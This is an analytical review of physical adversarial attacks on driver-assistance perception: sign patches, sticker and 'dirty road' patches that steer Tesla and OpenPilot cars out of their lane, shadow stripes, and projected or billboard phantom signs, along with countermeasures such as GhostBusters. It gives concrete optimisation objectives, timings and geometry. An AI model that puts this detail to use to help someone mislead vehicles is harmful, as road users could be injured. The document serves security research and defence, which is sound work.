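The studies that reported 97% and 6.67% differ in more than the type of attack. They used different cars, different signs and different ways of making the patterns, and the newer posters transfer far better between detectors than the older patterns do. A fair comparison would use hiding and appearing patterns made by the same method on the same car. Ma and colleagues also infer from memorisation that their false stop sign could reach 100% success against a whole sign recognition system, even at night. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it, as they tested the cars only in sunshine and with other signs.

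Other hiding attacks may also succeed more often than the low rate here suggests. The three attacks date from between 2017 and 2022, and their inventors did not design them for a car that needs to detect a sign only once. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) had already criticised attacks on STOP signs because researchers had tested them only on single AI components. It traced part of their weakness to the optimisation, which used unrealistic sign sizes and ignored how the vehicle moves. Correcting both raised the rate of traffic violations by around 70%. The 2023 result does not show whether such patterns also transfer to production cars.

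### The operational envelope of a patch

The system-level metrics require a success rate for every stretch of the approach, but most experiments measure it at only a few positions. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes a way to obtain the rest. It defines the operational envelope of a fixed patch as the set of conditions under which the patch works. Each condition combines the camera's position relative to the object, the direction it points and how its lens frames the scene. ODD attributes such as rainfall or lane width do not record these properties of one camera's view of one object.

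Researchers have usually estimated the effect of a new viewpoint by stretching, rotating and shrinking a picture of the patch and pasting it into a scene. This takes little effort, but it can leave the patch far too legible. A real sticker seen from the side becomes a narrow strip, and part of it may disappear from view. Driving simulators handle the geometry properly, but their streets are artificial. Photographing a printed patch from hundreds of positions gives the best evidence, but researchers would have to repeat the work for every patch and place.

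AdvScene starts from many photographs of a real, unaltered scene and fits a three-dimensional model to them using 3D Gaussian Splatting, which represents the scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged, coloured blobs. Software can then draw the scene from positions where nobody took a photograph. An existing attack method computes a patch for one of the photographs, which Yuan and Zhang call the anchor view. AdvScene adds this patch to the model by recolouring blobs on the object's surface and adding finer ones for detail. Constraints from the other photographs keep the patch from floating in front of the object or spilling into the background. The software then draws the scene from many viewpoints and runs a classifier or detector on each picture.

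To check the method, Yuan and Zhang printed patches and attached them to seven objects, three of which were traffic signs. They photographed each object from many positions, averaging about 305 images per scene, and used AdvScene to render the same views. The printed patches fooled an image classifier in 45.26% of the photographs, and the simulated patches fooled it in 45.96% of the rendered views. Yuan and Zhang report this difference of 0.70 percentage points as 99.30% agreement. Pasted-in patches fooled the classifier 51.72% of the time, which is 93.54% agreement.

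This measure is generous to both methods, because it compares overall rates and not individual pictures. Two methods that each succeed in half of the pictures would score 100% even if they never succeeded in the same one. Errors in opposite directions also cancel out, as they do here. The attack success rates for some of the distances and angles show this:

| Distance and viewing angle | Photographs of the printed patch | AdvScene | Pasted-in patch |
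|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1 to 3 m, under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 3 m or more, under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| 3 m or more, 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All positions | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

AdvScene's clearest advantage is at close range and steep angles, where the printed patch almost never worked but the pasted-in one appeared to work most of the time. From three metres outwards, AdvScene overestimated the attack's success rate by about 15 to 17 percentage points, while the pasted-in patch underestimated it by a smaller margin. Yuan and Zhang acknowledge the problem at longer distances and base their main conclusions on near and medium distances, but cars mostly need to read signs from much farther away than three metres.

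Despite that limit, the larger experiments show that a patch can work from some camera views and fail from others. Yuan and Zhang used 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of photographs taken around single objects, and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs recorded by Waymo's cars. For each scene they produced 2,457 views, changing one aspect of the camera at a time. Where needed, they subtracted the failures that occurred without a patch, because a detector may also miss a clean sign from an awkward angle.

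When a patch had to produce one particular wrong label, its success peaked near the anchor view and dropped sharply as the camera moved sideways, up, down, closer or farther away. Tilting the camera had little effect, since the patch stayed the same size and shape in the image. Patches that only had to suppress the right label or hide the object worked over a wider range of views, but they also weakened with distance and angle. In the Waymo scenes, the hiding effect faded faster and more unevenly. It was uneven because a car passes a sign on one side, so the sign becomes more oblique when the camera moves one way from the anchor view but not the other. The range of views over which the same patch worked also differed between the two detectors tested, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR.

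Yuan and Zhang then varied how they computed the patches. Patches optimised only for the anchor view worked from almost no other view. Averaging over simulated changes of angle, position and size made them work from a much wider range of views, while simulating only blur, noise and loss of resolution helped very little. Larger patches worked more often but still failed at unfavourable distances and angles.

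Part of the collapse may come from building each patch on a single photograph. RP2 averages over many real photographs, which should make its attacks work across a wider range of conditions. The experiments also varied distance and angle separately, although both change at once as a car drives past a sign. They did not include changes in lighting, weather or motion blur, and tested individual networks without tracking or sensor fusion.

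The narrow range of positions from which an attack works matters most when the car remembers signs. To hide a STOP sign from such a car, the attack has to work along the whole stretch of road from which the detector could otherwise read the sign. The YOLO v2 patterns that worked up to about nine metres would fail if the car had already detected the sign at 30 metres. A false sign has to fool the detector on only a small part of the car's path, provided the car gets there early enough to react.

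Yuan and Zhang also computed a patch for one object, such as a book, and applied it to other objects of the same kind in new scenes. Its success rate dropped almost to the level without any patch. If this held for road signs, an attacker would need a new pattern for every junction. But the test used everyday objects and the hardest kind of attack, which aims for a particular wrong label. The posters by Ma and colleagues fooled two production cars, although they were not computed for either car or for the place where it was tested.

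## Marks on the road surface that mislead lane keeping

Many cars only display the signs they read, but a lane-keeping system steers the car based on what it detects. Lane keeping was fitted to 1.4% of American vehicles of model year 2015 and 86.3% of those of model year 2023, according to figures cited in *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026). The simplest systems nudge the car back when it drifts towards a line. Most research on attacks concerns automated lane centring, a Level 2 feature that steers continuously to hold the car in the middle of its lane. It usually finds the lane with the front camera alone.

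### From lane lines to the steering wheel

Lane centring starts with lane detection. The software crops the camera image to the road ahead, and a neural network marks points along the left and right lane lines. The software then fits a smooth curve through each set of points. Lane lines change little from one image to the next, so many networks also use a summary of earlier images to steady the result.

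The software next works out a desired path, usually halfway between the two lines. If l(d) and r(d) are the sideways positions of the left and right lines at distance d ahead of the car, the path is

ρ(d) = ½ ( l(d) + r(d) )

An attacker can change the car's planned path without removing the lane lines. Shifting one detected line by a metre moves the path by half a metre. A control algorithm then picks the steering angle that best follows this path at the car's current speed.

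Finally, the steering motor turns the wheel, and the software limits how fast it turns. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives the limit for OpenPilot, an open-source Level 2 system that owners can add to more than 80 car models with a dashcam-like device. The steering angle can change by at most 0.25 degrees in each 10-millisecond control step. The lane detector processes a new image every 50 milliseconds, so the angle can change by at most 1.25 degrees over the five steps between images.

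This limit makes a single misread image harmless. If a pattern bends the detected lane enough that the controller commands a 90-degree turn, the steering wheel turns at most 1.25 degrees before the next image arrives. In that time, a car travelling at 45 mph moves a metre forward and at most about 0.3 millimetres sideways. If the detector reads the next image correctly, the controller starts turning the wheel back.

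The drift grows very fast when the system misreads every image, because each error adds to a steering angle that is already wrong. If only the rate limit restrained the steering, the drift would grow with the cube of time. A rough calculation with typical car dimensions at 45 mph gives about 9 centimetres after half a second (ten images) and about 70 centimetres after a full second.

An attack on lane centring has to work on many images in a row, which becomes harder once the car starts to drift. If a road marking pushes the car to the left, the camera views the next stretch of road from farther left and at a different angle, so a pattern that works only from the middle of the lane soon stops working. This problem hardly arises with a doctored stop sign, because an approaching car follows much the same course whether or not the detector misses the sign.

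### Small marks on a Tesla

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on the lane detection of a Tesla Model S running 2018 software. The lab, part of the Chinese internet company Tencent, had gained access to the car's driving computer. It could feed in altered camera images and read out the detected lanes, but it could not inspect the neural network.

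The team first tried to stop the car from detecting a real lane line. Heavy digital noise over the line worked, but lighter noise had almost no effect. On a real road, patches around the left line made it vanish from the car's display, but the team thought any driver would notice the patches. The team concluded that the detector was robust, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

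A detector that accepts broken lines might also accept marks that are not lines, so the team tried the opposite attack. Adding three small squares to a camera image was enough to make the detector report a false lane with high confidence. The team then put a few small stickers on the ground at a junction and let the car cross it with Autosteer, Tesla's lane-centring function, switched on. The system treated the stickers as a continuation of the lane and steered the car into the lane for oncoming traffic.

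Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Good to Be Safe*, turned this into a systematic search. They gave every candidate marking a score:

S = visibility of the false lane / visibility of the marking

The score divides the network's total confidence over the pixels it assigns to the false lane by the total brightness the marking adds to the pixels it covers. A high score means that a faint marking produces a strong lane detection. Without access to the network's parameters, the team could not calculate how to improve a marking, so it used search methods that try many candidates and move towards the better ones. In one image, a thin strip that brightened the road by 12 steps on a scale of 255 made the car detect a clear lane where it had detected none.

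The attack scored highest on clean, empty ground, where lane detection is normally easier, at 579 in a bright scene and 563 in a dim garage. It scored 177 and 315 on ground with other objects in view, and 108 on dirty ground. On a real surface, the car detected the false lane in both bright and dark surroundings.

At a crossroads, the marks led the car 5.1 metres sideways into the oncoming lane, where it kept driving. Jing and colleagues say that this takes only 0.918 seconds at 40 km/h, less than the 1.20 to 1.35 seconds that drivers need to react to something unexpected. They almost certainly calculated this time rather than measuring it, because it is exactly what a car would need if it travelled at 30 degrees to the road from the start. A car that starts out straight would need a sideways acceleration of at least 12 m/s² to get that far in 0.918 seconds, which is more than ordinary tyres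 can provide. At a brisk 3 m/s², it would take almost two seconds.

The two publications describe the same kind of car with the same software version, and members of Keen Lab took part in both. They are good evidence about one product in 2018 but little evidence about lane detection in Teslas today. They do show that the weakness came from too much sensitivity. A detector has to accept worn paint because it is common on real roads, but the more worn the paint it accepts, the more likely it is to accept a strip of tape.

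### A patch that keeps working as the car moves

Sato and colleagues designed an attack for ordinary marked roads, where the real lane lines can counteract the false information. Their patch looks like a dirty road repair. It uses only shades of grey, its pattern is darker than the lane lines, and it reproduces the real lines wherever it covers them. A person looking at it still sees the lane in its correct place.

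The attack is white-box, and its main novelty is the way it deals with the car's own movement. In principle, the attacker could drive towards each new version of the patch and record what the camera sees, but the calculation needs thousands of versions. Sato and colleagues instead start from one recording of a normal drive and work out how the images would change. For a patch P and a car in state sₜ (its position, heading and speed at image t), they repeat three steps:

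xₜ = view(P, sₜ)

τₜ = steer(xₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = move(sₜ, τₜ)

The first step shifts and rotates the recorded road, with the patch on it, to match the car's current position. The second runs the lane-centring software on that image to get a steering angle. The third uses a simple model of the car's motion to predict where that angle takes the car, and the predicted position determines the next image.

The attacker then needs a quantity to improve. Steering angle would be the obvious choice, but the control software contains steps through which nobody can easily calculate the effect of a single pixel. Sato and colleagues therefore use the slope of the desired path. For an attack to the left, they look for the patch that makes the sum

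Σₜ Σ_d ρₜ′(d)

as large as possible, with a penalty for visible changes to the patch. Here ρₜ′(d) is the slope of the path at distance d in image t. The controller tries to follow the path, so a path that bends to the left turns the wheel to the left.

They tested the attack on OpenPilot with 40 ten-second recordings of a Toyota RAV4 in California, half from motorways and half from local roads. They tried to push the car both left and right in each recording, which gave 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the car drifted far enough to leave its lane within 2.5 seconds, the time the team assumed a driver needs to react. The required drift was 0.735 metres on a motorway and 0.285 metres on a narrower local road.

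The least visible version of the patch succeeded in 97.5% of attacks, and two versions that were easier to see succeeded in 100%. Successful attacks took 0.903 seconds on average with the least visible patch and slightly less with the others. A car at 45 mph restrained only by the steering rate limit would need a little over 0.7 seconds to drift 0.285 metres, so the patches probably made the software turn the wheel almost as fast as the limit allows.

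The team also compared the patch with two simpler attacks. One averaged over views, as earlier work on signs had done, but did not model how the car moves. The other drew the best straight white line that fitted into the same area of road.

| Length of the altered area | Patch with motion model | Patch averaged over views | Drawn white line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 3% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% | 14% |
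| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

Modelling the movement accounts for much of the attack's strength, but patch size also matters. The patches with the 97.5% to 100% rates covered the full lane width for 24 to 36 metres, which is very large for an object placed on a public road.

All these results come from patches added digitally to recorded images. To test a printed patch, the team built a 1:12 scale paper road and placed the real OpenPilot camera in front of it. Without the patch, the software output a steering angle of 0.9 degrees to the right. With it, the angle was 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees the team had calculated. The angle stayed between 20 and 25 degrees under 12 light levels, from roughly dusk to overcast midday. The camera's automatic exposure keeps the images similar as the light changes, which helps both normal driving and the attack.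 The tests did not include light as bright as direct sun.

A patch calculated for one version of OpenPilot's network also worked on two other versions in 63% of cases on average. This is an easy test of whether patches transfer between networks, because the same developers built all three for the same product.

### What the collisions show

To test whether leaving the lane would lead to a crash, the team ran OpenPilot in a driving simulator, on a motorway with a concrete barrier beside the lane and on a local road with an oncoming lorry. The car hit the barrier or the lorry in every run with the patch, and never drifted more than about two centimetres in the runs without it. On average, it reached the barrier after 0.97 seconds and the lorry after 1.36 seconds. The simulated patch was 70 metres long, about twice as long as the longest patch tested on recordings.

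The simulator did not include emergency braking or collision warnings, so Sato and colleagues ran tests in a real Toyota Camry with OpenPilot on a quiet dead-end road. They placed cardboard boxes just outside the lane and drove at about 28 mph. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it.

In these runs, the team replaced the lane detector's output with false lanes recorded in the simulator, with no printed patch on the road. The trials therefore show how the car responds to a particular detector failure, but not that a patch on the road would cause that failure while the car moves. Sato and colleagues list the missing end-to-end test among their limitations.

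The car's other safety functions helped little in the trials. The lane departure warning stayed silent because it uses the same lane detector as the steering, which registered the car as correctly positioned in the false lane. The collision warning came in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. Automatic emergency braking never intervened. The braking result may not carry over to real obstacles such as lorries, because cardboard reflects radar poorly and the boxes were smaller than the targets in standard crash tests.

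### Roads with and without lane lines

Sato and colleagues have a serious objection to the Tesla experiments. Lane centring is meant for roads with lane lines, and Keen Lab's car had none to follow when it crossed the junction. Keen Lab's attack therefore took place outside the operational design domain, whereas the attack by Sato and colleagues stayed within it. The five camera images that Jing and colleagues used for their search support the objection, because the car had detected no lane on the relevant side in any of them before the team added a mark.

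The drawn lines in the table also suggest that small marks work mainly where there are no real lane lines. Where real lines were present, even the best 12-metre white line misled OpenPilot in only 3% of scenarios, and the stickers used against the Tesla covered less than half that length.

The Tesla result is still relevant to ordinary driving despite this objection, because Autosteer stayed on across the junction and drivers often meet junctions, worn paint and resurfaced roads. The stickers also imitated the missing lane lines, so a car that checks for visible lines before it steers would have found some.

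The weak result for drawn lines doesn't hold for all lane detectors either. Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, connected four academic detectors to OpenPilot's steering software and simulated 40 attacks on marked motorways. Each represents a different way of finding lanes. SCNN classifies every pixel, UltraFast looks for one lane point in each row of the image, PolyLaneNet fits a curve directly, and LaneATT adjusts a set of straight candidate lines. The table gives the share of attacks that pushed the car out of its lane in the intended direction. Its last column gives the share of normal drives in which the car strayed from the human driver's course by the same distance.

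| Detector | Dirty patch, white-box | Dirty patch, black-box | Drawn line, black-box | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 78% | 53% | 90% | 20% |
| SCNN | 78% | 43% | 58% | 30% |
| UltraFast | 75% | 50% | 83% | 25% |
| PolyLaneNet | 48% | 25% | 30% | 5% |

For an attacker without access to the model, a plain white line worked better than a computed patch on all four detectors. Sato and Chen suspect that LaneATT is so easy to fool because it starts from straight lines. The drawn lines could stretch across 36 metres, and at that length OpenPilot also followed a drawn line in about half of the scenarios. However, three of the four detectors strayed in 20% to 30% of drives even without an attack. They were therefore much less reliable than a production system, and their weaknesses may not be typical of one.

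Lines optimised against LaneATT pushed PolyLaneNet out of the lane, in one direction or the other, in 90% of cases, while lines optimised against PolyLaneNet itself did so in only 48%. PolyLaneNet therefore looks the most robust mainly because the search failed to find the lines that work against it. Any low success rate in a black-box test may likewise reflect a weak search rather than a robust detector.

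The experiment also shows that standard benchmarks can be badly misleading. They count a detected lane point as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true one. A detected lane that runs parallel to the real one but 25 pixels away scores zero, even though the car would steer straight. A lane that bends sharply can still score well if most of its points are close enough. LaneATT had the best scores on normal images and under both black-box attacks, yet it was the easiest of the four to push out of its lane. Tests on traffic signs show the same gap between model-level and system-level success.

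### Stripes of sunlight

A more recent attack doesn't require touching the road. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes placing a cover beside the road to cast a shadow across it. Openings in the cover let through stripes of sunlight that look like painted lines.

The paper traces the effect to the way software handles shadows. The brightness of a point in an image is the product of the light that falls on the surface and the share of it that the surface reflects. In a shadow, the light is weaker by some factor A, so the image becomes

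shadowed image = A × full light × reflectance

Shadow-removal software estimates how much a shadow darkens the road and reverses the effect, so that the shadow of a tree doesn't hide the lane lines. It looks for dark regions and tends to correct dark stripes that resemble lines. A sunlit stripe within a shadow is already at full brightness, so the software doesn't change it. If the software corrected the surrounding shadow perfectly, the stripe would blend into the rest of the road, but any error leaves a bright band with sharp edges. Many detectors would mistake such a band for paint even without shadow removal.

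The team searched for effective stripes against three recent detectors, CLRerNet, HybridNets and TwinLiteNet. In simulations with OpenPilot, the stripes caused violations in up to 100% of runs in two scenarios, a missed left turn and a head-on collision. In a real-world test, a car running OpenPilot on a Comma 3X dashcam computer left its lane and hit a barrier. This test went further than the dirty-patch trials because the false lane came from light on a real surface, not from a replayed recording. Of the people shown the pattern under simulated driving conditions, 83.6% did not notice it.

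The attack is limited by its need for sunlight. The stripes move through the day and disappear under cloud, and the paper says the geometry works best on roads that run north to south. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also notes that shadow attacks rely heavily on particular times and weather. An attacker could not choose when a given car meets the pattern, though a car that passes every sunny morning might meet it often. A description of operating conditions would record those mornings as dry and bright, without showing the hazard.

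Replacing the lane detector with a different kind of network has not removed the problem. The 2025 paper introduces a physical roadside attack on a newer kind of system, which builds a small map of lane lines, kerbs and crossings from its sensors as it drives. *Beyond Crash* (2026) presents attacks that steer cars driven by end-to-end models.

### Checks on a false lane

Simple clean-up of the camera image does not help much. Sato and colleagues tried five methods that alter the image, such as by compressing or blurring it, before the detector receives it. Each could weaken the attack at some setting, but at settings where the car still drove normally in all the recordings, the attack succeeded in 99% to 100% of them. The shadow study also found little benefit from such methods.

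Comparing successive images works better. In the shadow study, a filter that tracks lanes over time and rejects sudden changes blocked 58.5% to 68.0% of the false lanes. But a false lane that bends gradually should be harder to reject than one that appears abruptly.

Jing and colleagues suggest rejecting lines that are much thinner than real ones or turn too sharply. This simple check would catch the markings from their own attack, but not a dirty patch, which changes the shape of the real lines. A detailed map could provide an independent check, as could lidar, which detects the difference in reflection between paint and tarmac. Sato and colleagues consider maps more practical for private cars, though errors in the car's estimated position would produce false alarms, and the maps need regular updates.

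Level 2 cars rely mainly on the driver to counter these attacks. Tesla told Tencent Keen Security Lab that the lab's demonstration was not a real-world concern because "a driver can easily override Autopilot at any time" and should always be ready to do so. When Jing and colleagues reported their results, Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour, repeated that the driver must pay full attention, and did not mention a fix.

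The driver can still steer and brake during such an attack, as Tesla says, but has to notice the problem in time, and the car may give no sign of it. Yang and colleagues examined 39,800 seconds of ordinary driving, without any attacks, in 13 production models from three manufacturers. They compared the lane status on the dashboard with the confidence of a separate vision system and with the driver's steering. Because the true visibility of the lane lines at each moment is unknown, they used a statistical model that estimates how reliable each signal is from the pattern of agreement between them. By this estimate, the dashboard showed the lane as not detected in only 47% of the seconds in which the lines were hard to perceive.

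The dashboard would probably give even less warning of an attack. The cars that Yang and colleagues studied often failed to report that they could hardly detect a lane, but a successful attack with road markings produces a lane that the detector finds easily. The display would show a detected lane, and the first sign of trouble would be the car's movement.

The driver then has about a second. Sato and colleagues use a reaction time of 2.5 seconds from a Californian handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act. The handbook is about braking, and a driver whose hands rest on the wheel may feel it turn and respond sooner. But even 1.20 seconds, the low end of the range Jing and colleagues cite, is longer than the 0.9 seconds the dirty patch needed on average to push the car out of its lane. A quick driver could still prevent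 many collisions after that, especially where the next lane is empty.

Drivers could also take over before they reach the patch if it looked suspicious. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Deployability Improvement, Stealthiness User Study, and Safety Impact Assessment on Real Vehicle*, showed 100 drivers still pictures of the approach and asked at each one whether they would take the wheel. At 2.5 seconds before the car would leave its lane, fewer than 15% would have taken over for the two less visible patches, about as many as for a plain road repair. For the most visible patch, the share was still below 25% one second before the car would leave its lane.

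The team acknowledges that its survey is biased. It included only people who had said, after seeing the same road without a patch, that they would leave the system on, so it measured the reactions of drivers already inclined to trust lane centring. Those drivers are the most likely to be using it when they reach the patch, but their responses to a still picture on a computer screen reveal little about how closely they would be watching the road.

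## Projected and on-screen images taken for real objects

A phantom is an ordinary picture of a pedestrian or a traffic sign, and the attack succeeds when the car reacts to it as it would to the real thing.

### Why a flat picture passes for an object

A detector learns from photographs in which real pedestrians, cars and signs have been labeled. It becomes good at matching outlines and edges, but the training photographs rarely include a projected pedestrian labeled as fake, so training doesn't teach the network to tell the two apart. *bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) shows standard detectors drawing pedestrian boxes around the people in billboard and bus advertisements.

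A phantom can be taken for a real object even in an odd location. The same team projected traffic signs onto the leaves of a tree and drove towards them at about 25 km/h in a car with a Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on windscreen camera that shows warnings on a small display. The device reported the signs as genuine.

A car could check whether a pedestrian is real by measuring depth, since a picture on the tarmac has no height and returns no radar echo. The Tesla Model X that the group used in other tests had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors, yet it braked for a projected pedestrian. Paganini (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, reprints the researchers' guess that this is probably the result of a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car reacts to an obstacle even if only the camera detects it.

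Such a policy is easy to justify. If p is the probability that the object is real, braking is the better choice whenever

p × (cost of hitting it) > (1 − p) × (cost of braking for nothing)

If a collision is a thousand times as bad as needless braking, the car should brake whenever the probability that the object is real exceeds about 0.1%. A missing radar echo would seldom push the probability that low, because pedestrians reflect radar weakly and the sensor can miss a real one. In *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a WIRED article reprinted by Ben-Gurion University, Ben Nassi, who led the research papers, likewise says that a system that ignored anything its other sensors did not confirm would probably have some accidents.

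Depth helps much less with signs, because a wall or a screen showing a false one is a solid surface too.

### A pedestrian on the tarmac and a sign from a drone

The main experiments are in *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020), where ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems. They covered the Mobileye device and a Tesla Model X with versions 2.5 and 3 of Tesla's driving hardware.

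For the pedestrian test, the team closed a road with the authorities' permission and projected a human figure onto the surface. The Tesla, with hardware 2.5, approached with cruise control set to 18 mph, showed a pedestrian on its display and automatically braked to 14 mph. In another demonstration, projected lane lines led a Tesla with the same hardware across the yellow line towards the oncoming lane.

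The team presents both as demonstrations, so they show that the car can react this way but not how often it does. A drop of 4 mph at low speed is also a mild reaction. Harder braking in fast, dense traffic would be much more dangerous, but the team did not test it.

Nassi, Nassi and colleagues tested the Mobileye device more systematically in *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*. They drove towards projected speed limit signs at about 25 km/h, making 20 drives for every hour of the day. The device accepted false signs at all hours, but most often in the evening and at night. It recognised them from about 5 to 16 metres away. It accepted signs in every wrong colour tested but rejected all seven wrong shapes, including a triangle and a star.

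The team also projected 21 numbers, most of which do not appear on real speed limit signs. The device ignored 15 of them, read a 5 as 5, and misread the other five as limits that do exist, for example 88 as 80 and 190 as 110. The team concluded that the device does not ignore incorrect limits, but these results are more mixed. A check for plausible numbers therefore blocked most of the false signs in this test, but it cannot block a plausible number in the wrong place.

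In the drone demonstration, a drone with a small projector showed a 90 km/h sign on a building beside a city street with a 30 km/h limit, and the Mobileye 630 PRO in a passing car displayed 90. The car did not speed up because the device only informs the driver. The team did not use a drone in the Tesla test because local rules ban drones near roads.

Mobileye and Tesla both declined to treat the results as a security flaw, according to the researchers' account in Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*. Mobileye replied that the system "saw an image of a street sign, and this is good enough". Mobileye described the device fairly, but also conceded the researchers' point that the device has no test for whether a sign is genuine.

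Tesla would not comment because the researchers had switched on an experimental stop-sign function in the car. The researchers replied that the function did not affect the braking or the lane change, and they left the stop-sign demonstration out of that version of the paper.

### Half a second in an advertisement

A driver has time to notice a projected figure that stays on the road, so the team measured how briefly a phantom can appear and still fool the car. They put a white screen two metres in front of the Tesla and played 24 videos of a stop sign. The first video showed the sign for one frame in each of 24 seconds, the second for two frames in each of 23 seconds, and so on until the last, which showed it once for a full second.

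The car detected every sign that appeared for more than about 0.42 seconds. If the team played each video once, this result is based on about a hundred showings, enough to be fairly reliable for this setup. But the test was easy for the car because it used one kind of sign, which filled much of the view at very short range. A smaller or more distant sign might have to stay visible for longer.

The group reported a minimum of 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye device, and 0.1 seconds was enough in the projector study. Both devices probably wait for several images that agree, as most trackers do. At twenty images a second, 0.42 seconds is about eight images and 0.125 seconds is two or three.

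At 30 mph, a car covers about 5.6 metres while a phantom is shown for 0.42 seconds, and 1.7 metres if it is shown for an eighth of a second. At 70 mph, the distances are about 13 and 4 metres. Drivers need more than a second to react to something unexpected, so the phantom can be gone before they respond.

In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested this attack on a Tesla with hardware 3, the newer version. They inserted a stop sign into the upper left corner of a McDonald's advertisement for half a second and played the advertisement on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road. With Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on, the Tesla detected the sign and stopped in the middle of the road.

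The team used a television in place of an internet-connected billboard because it did not want to hack one. A real billboard is much larger, but it stands beside the road, often farther away and at an angle, and a car may pass it at several times the speed of the campus test. The researchers told WIRED that the method would be easy to adapt to a motorway billboard, but the test does not show this.

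Spatial memorisation could make such short phantoms more effective, because the car needs to detect a false sign only once. Wang and colleagues calculate that, for cars with this memory, the success rates of hiding and appearing attacks can differ by 93.8 percentage points or more. However, the sign in their memory test was visible for one second, and they did not test shorter times or signs on a screen.

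### Four networks that judge one sign

The group also proposed a countermeasure, GhostBusters, that needs only the camera. When the detector finds a sign, the software cuts it out of the image with its surroundings, and four small neural networks examine different aspects:

- The context network receives the surroundings with the sign itself blanked out, and estimates whether a sign is likely to stand there.
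- The surface network checks the face of the sign for textures such as leaves or bricks.
- The light network works from the brightness of each pixel, because a projected sign gives off more light than a real one reflects.
- The depth network uses the movement between successive images. As the car drives, nearby things shift more than distant ones, so a sign on a post moves against its background, while a picture on a wall moves with the wall.

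A fifth network combines the internal results of these four and decides whether the sign is real. The researchers split the task because a single network would rely mainly on brightness, the easiest clue, and would fail whenever an attacker matched the brightness of a real sign.

GhostBusters was trained on dashcam pictures of real signs, taken on city streets at night, and of signs projected onto nine surfaces. On 5,108 other pictures from the same collections, it detected 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting a real sign. A single network trained on the whole task detected 97.6%. Adding GhostBusters to seven existing sign detectors cut the success rate of phantoms from about 90% to below 1% on average. It takes about 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card, so speed should not be an obstacle.

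The test produced no false alarms, but even if all 5,108 pictures had shown real signs, it could not rule out an error rate of about one in 1,700. At that rate, a car that meets 100 signs an hour would reject a real one about every 17 hours. In most places, rejecting a real stop sign is worse than obeying a false one, so a carmaker would need a far larger test before letting the system overrule the detector.

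A bigger limitation is that the false signs in the pictures were all projections, while the group's own billboard demonstration used a screen. A stop sign in an advertisement has a smooth surface and moves between images much as a real flat sign would, so GhostBusters would have to rely on brightness and context. The context network learned from street scenes with and without signs, rather than from signs surrounded by advertising. GhostBusters might still catch such a sign, but the 99.4% is weak evidence that it would.

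The team tried eight known white-box methods of computing changes that fool a network. Under these attacks, the combined system beat each of its four parts in accuracy by more than 50% on average. An attacker with a projector controls the pixels but has little influence over how the image moves relative to its background. Real projections would also have to work despite sunlight, headlights and uneven walls. However, GhostBusters examines only signs, so it would not have stopped the Tesla from braking for the pedestrian.

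Lidar offers a more direct check. In WIRED's article, Charlie Miller, then the lead vehicle security architect at the robotaxi company Cruise, says these attacks would not have worked on most truly autonomous cars, because lidar measures distance regardless of what a billboard shows. The Ben-Gurion group did not test such cars.

Miller is probably right about pedestrians, unless the attacker also spoofs the lidar. Lidar helps less against false signs, although it can rule out a panel of the wrong size or height.

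### Darkness, daylight and advertisements

Sunlight washes out projected images, and a bright human figure on a dark road is easy for people to notice. The Tesla experiments with projections took place at night, and *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) lists the restriction to night-time as the main limit of the method. In the Mobileye tests, the device accepted some projected signs in daytime, but these were small pictures on a white screen close to the projector. Infrared projection might be harder to notice, because a camera may register infrared light that drivers cannot see.

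Advertising screens avoid the problem of daylight, because they have to be legible in sunshine. The attack is also less likely to be discovered. A sign shown for half a second in the corner of a moving advertisement is much harder to notice than a figure projected onto the road, and nobody has a reason to remove the billboard. However, the attacker needs control of a screen that faces a suitable stretch of road.

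Printed advertisements can also be mistaken for road signs. Nassi, Shams and colleagues took a lottery advertisement with winning numbers in circles, which resemble European speed limit signs, and changed a 35 to a 30. They fixed the print to the back of a car and followed it through a closed car park with the Mobileye device, which displayed a limit of 30 km/h. The device also displayed 50 km/h, a number in the original advertisement, so part of the effect did not depend on the alteration.

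A printed image works in daylight and stays in place for weeks, but anyone can find it. The test was at low speed with the advertisement directly ahead, and again the only effect was a message on a display. The "dangerous swerving or stopping" that the paper mentions could happen only in a car that acts on such readings.

### Pictures that look solid from one viewpoint

Street artists paint pictures on pavements that look three-dimensional from one spot and stretched from everywhere else. Shuvo and Hossain study whether such a painting could make a car detect another vehicle on an empty road. The geometry follows from similar triangles. If the camera is at height H and the false object should appear to stand at distance d with height h and width w, the painting has to extend beyond that point by

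L = d × h / (H − h)

and its far edge has to be w × H / (H − h) wide.

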